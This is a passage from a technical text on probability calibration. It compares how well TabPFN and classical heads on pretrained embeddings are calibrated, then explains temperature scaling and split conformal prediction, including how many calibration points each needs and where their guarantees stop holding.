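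Reducing the embeddings put logistic regression at a disadvantage, because it can use all their directions. In a smaller comparison with ten classes and 100 examples per class, Zhang and colleagues gave it the full embeddings. Its mean accuracy rose from 0.897 to 0.914, level with TabPFN's 0.913, and its NLL fell from 0.537 to 0.335, against TabPFN's 0.261. TabPFN's remaining lead in NLL came almost entirely from two of the seven datasets, one of newsgroup posts and one of spoken commands. Logistic regression had the lower NLL on four of the other five. On one of these, recordings of spoken digits, it also had the lower ECE, at 0.016 against TabPFN's 0.058. So TabPFN was better calibrated on average, but not on every dataset.

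The study compared TabPFN with nearest neighbours, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, four methods based on decision trees and a small neural network, but not with a GP. It therefore can't show whether a GP on the same embeddings would have been better or worse calibrated than TabPFN. Its test examples also all came from the same source as its training examples, so it provides no evidence about unfamiliar inputs, where a GP head might have an advantage. It does set a baseline that a hybrid should have to beat. In a separate experiment on frozen satellite-image features, a GP head was worse calibrated on clean images than even a linear layer.

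Several other pretrained tabular models are also well calibrated. Zhang and colleagues tested six besides TabPFN v2.5, using 100 examples per class and 96 directions. All except the oldest, TabPFN v2, had a lower ECE than the best of three classical heads. The best two reached 0.019, compared with 0.031 for TabPFN v2.5.

They also replaced the output layer of fine-tuned networks with TabPFN, as a user might do with a GP. This improved or tied accuracy in 29 of 32 cases and lowered the average ECE from 0.13–0.23 to 0.02–0.07. But on newsgroup posts, TabPFN was worse calibrated on the fine-tuned features (ECE of 0.06–0.11) than on the frozen ones (0.03–0.06), possibly because fine-tuning had already fitted the features to the same labels that TabPFN then received as context. This can also happen with a GP head.

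### Temperature scaling

Suppose a user already has a classifier and only wants to correct its confidence. Temperature scaling divides all the class scores $z_c$ by a single number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(z_c/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

The user picks the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on held-out labels. In a two-class problem, a score difference of 3 gives a probability of 0.95 with $T=1$ and 0.82 with $T=2$. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

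The fitted $T$ can't have a worse NLL than $T=1$ on the held-out labels used to fit it, but it can on new data. A single temperature also can't correct a model that is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others, or flag an unfamiliar photograph that the network scores like a familiar one.

Even so, it removed most of the calibration gap between TabPFN and the other models. The table gives averages for ten classes, 100 examples per class and 96 directions.

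| Head | Accuracy | ECE | ECE, scaled | NLL | NLL, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2.5 | 0.913 | 0.027 | 0.018 | 0.261 | 0.256 |
| Logistic regression | 0.897 | 0.065 | 0.020 | 0.537 | 0.319 |
| Small neural network | 0.900 | 0.054 | 0.020 | 0.422 | 0.315 |
| Random forest | 0.875 | 0.256 | 0.021 | 0.704 | 0.411 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.866 | 0.034 | 0.037 | 1.530 | 1.521 |

After scaling, most of the heads had nearly the same ECE, and the differences are too small to mean much. TabPFN still had a lower NLL, partly because it was more accurate. Scaling improved TabPFN too, so its raw probabilities weren't perfectly calibrated. *TabPFN-3* (2026) lists temperature scaling as an optional last step for classification, and in August 2026 TabPFN's developer, Prior Labs (2026), added an option to recalibrate regression outputs against held-out data.

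The number of held-out labels that temperature scaling needs depends on how miscalibrated the model is. Suppose a two-class model makes every prediction with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, so the ideal $T$ is 1. Fitting $T$ then sets the confidence equal to the accuracy on the held-out labels. With 50 labels, that accuracy has a standard error of 0.04, so scaling would typically move the confidence from the correct 90% to somewhere between 86% and 94%. The standard error falls to 0.02 with 200 labels and 0.01 with 1,000. Fifty labels can therefore improve the calibration of a model that is 95% confident and right 75% of the time, but they may well worsen it for a model whose confidence is off by two points.

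One result from Zhang and colleagues fits this estimate. A fine-tuned network for spoken digits was right 98% of the time but never more than 25% confident, because training had stopped before its scores could grow. Fitting $T$ on 100 held-out examples reduced the network's ECE from 0.795 to 0.016.

A user with few labels can fit $T$ without setting any aside. For the table above, the researchers split the training data into five parts, trained each head on every set of four parts and used it to predict the remaining one. They fitted $T$ to all these predictions, then retrained the head on all the training data. The smallest dataset they treated this way had 1,000 examples, so there is no direct evidence for 50 or 100. For a hybrid, the cross-validation has to include the network's training, because predictions for the held-out part will look better than they should if the network has already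 used all the labels.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the model's intervals with ones whose coverage holds whatever the model. For regression, the split version works as follows.

1. Train the model on part of the data and set aside $n$ labelled calibration points.
2. For each calibration point, compute a score, such as the size of the prediction error divided by the model's stated standard deviation.
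3. For a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, take the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest score and call it $\hat q$.
4. For a new input with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, report the interval from $\mu - \hat q\sigma$ to $\mu + \hat q\sigma$.

A new point's score is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores, so it is at most $\hat q$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This holds even if the errors are not normal or the kernel is wrong, provided the calibration points come from the same source as the new inputs and are not used in training. A badly overfitted hybrid would also get this coverage, but its intervals would be wide.

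The formula in step 3 implies a minimum sample size. If $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ is greater than $n$, there is no score of the required rank and the interval is infinite. Finite 90% intervals therefore need at least 9 calibration points, 95% intervals need 19 and 99% intervals need 99. At the minimum, $\hat q$ is the largest score, so a single unusual measurement sets the width of every interval.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, and a laboratory has only one. For a 90% target, the standard deviation of the actual coverage is about 9 percentage points with 9 calibration examples, 4 with 50 and 2 with 200. Temperature scaling has nearly the same errors because both methods estimate a proportion near 90%. If a laboratory with 200 labels set aside 50 for calibration, it would train on the other 150 and typically get coverage between 86% and 94%.

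Coverage can also be uneven. Intervals that cover 97% of the targets for the easiest nine tenths of inputs and 27% for the hardest tenth still have 90% coverage overall. Dividing by $\sigma$ in step 2 helps if the model's standard deviation is larger for the hard inputs, so a GP head with good uncertainty estimates is still useful when conformal prediction sets the average width.

For classification, the output is a set of classes instead of an interval, and good calibration doesn't by itself make that set small. Zhang and colleagues tested a method that adds classes in order of probability until the total reaches a threshold set on calibration data. With ten classes and a 90% target, TabPFN's sets averaged 5.5 classes and contained the true class 99.7% of the time. Nearest neighbours reached 95% coverage with 1.8 classes, although its probabilities were much worse. TabPFN's sets were large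 because the method always kept the last class it added, even when it needed only a small part of that class's probability to reach the threshold. A randomised version that sometimes drops this class brought TabPFN's coverage to 91.4% and its sets to 1.39 classes, against 1.50 for nearest neighbours.

The conformal guarantee does not cover inputs from a new source, such as slides from another laboratory with a different stain. If a network with collapsed features gives those slides a small $\sigma$, their conformal intervals will be narrow too. The problem won't show up in the calibration data, which all came from the original source.
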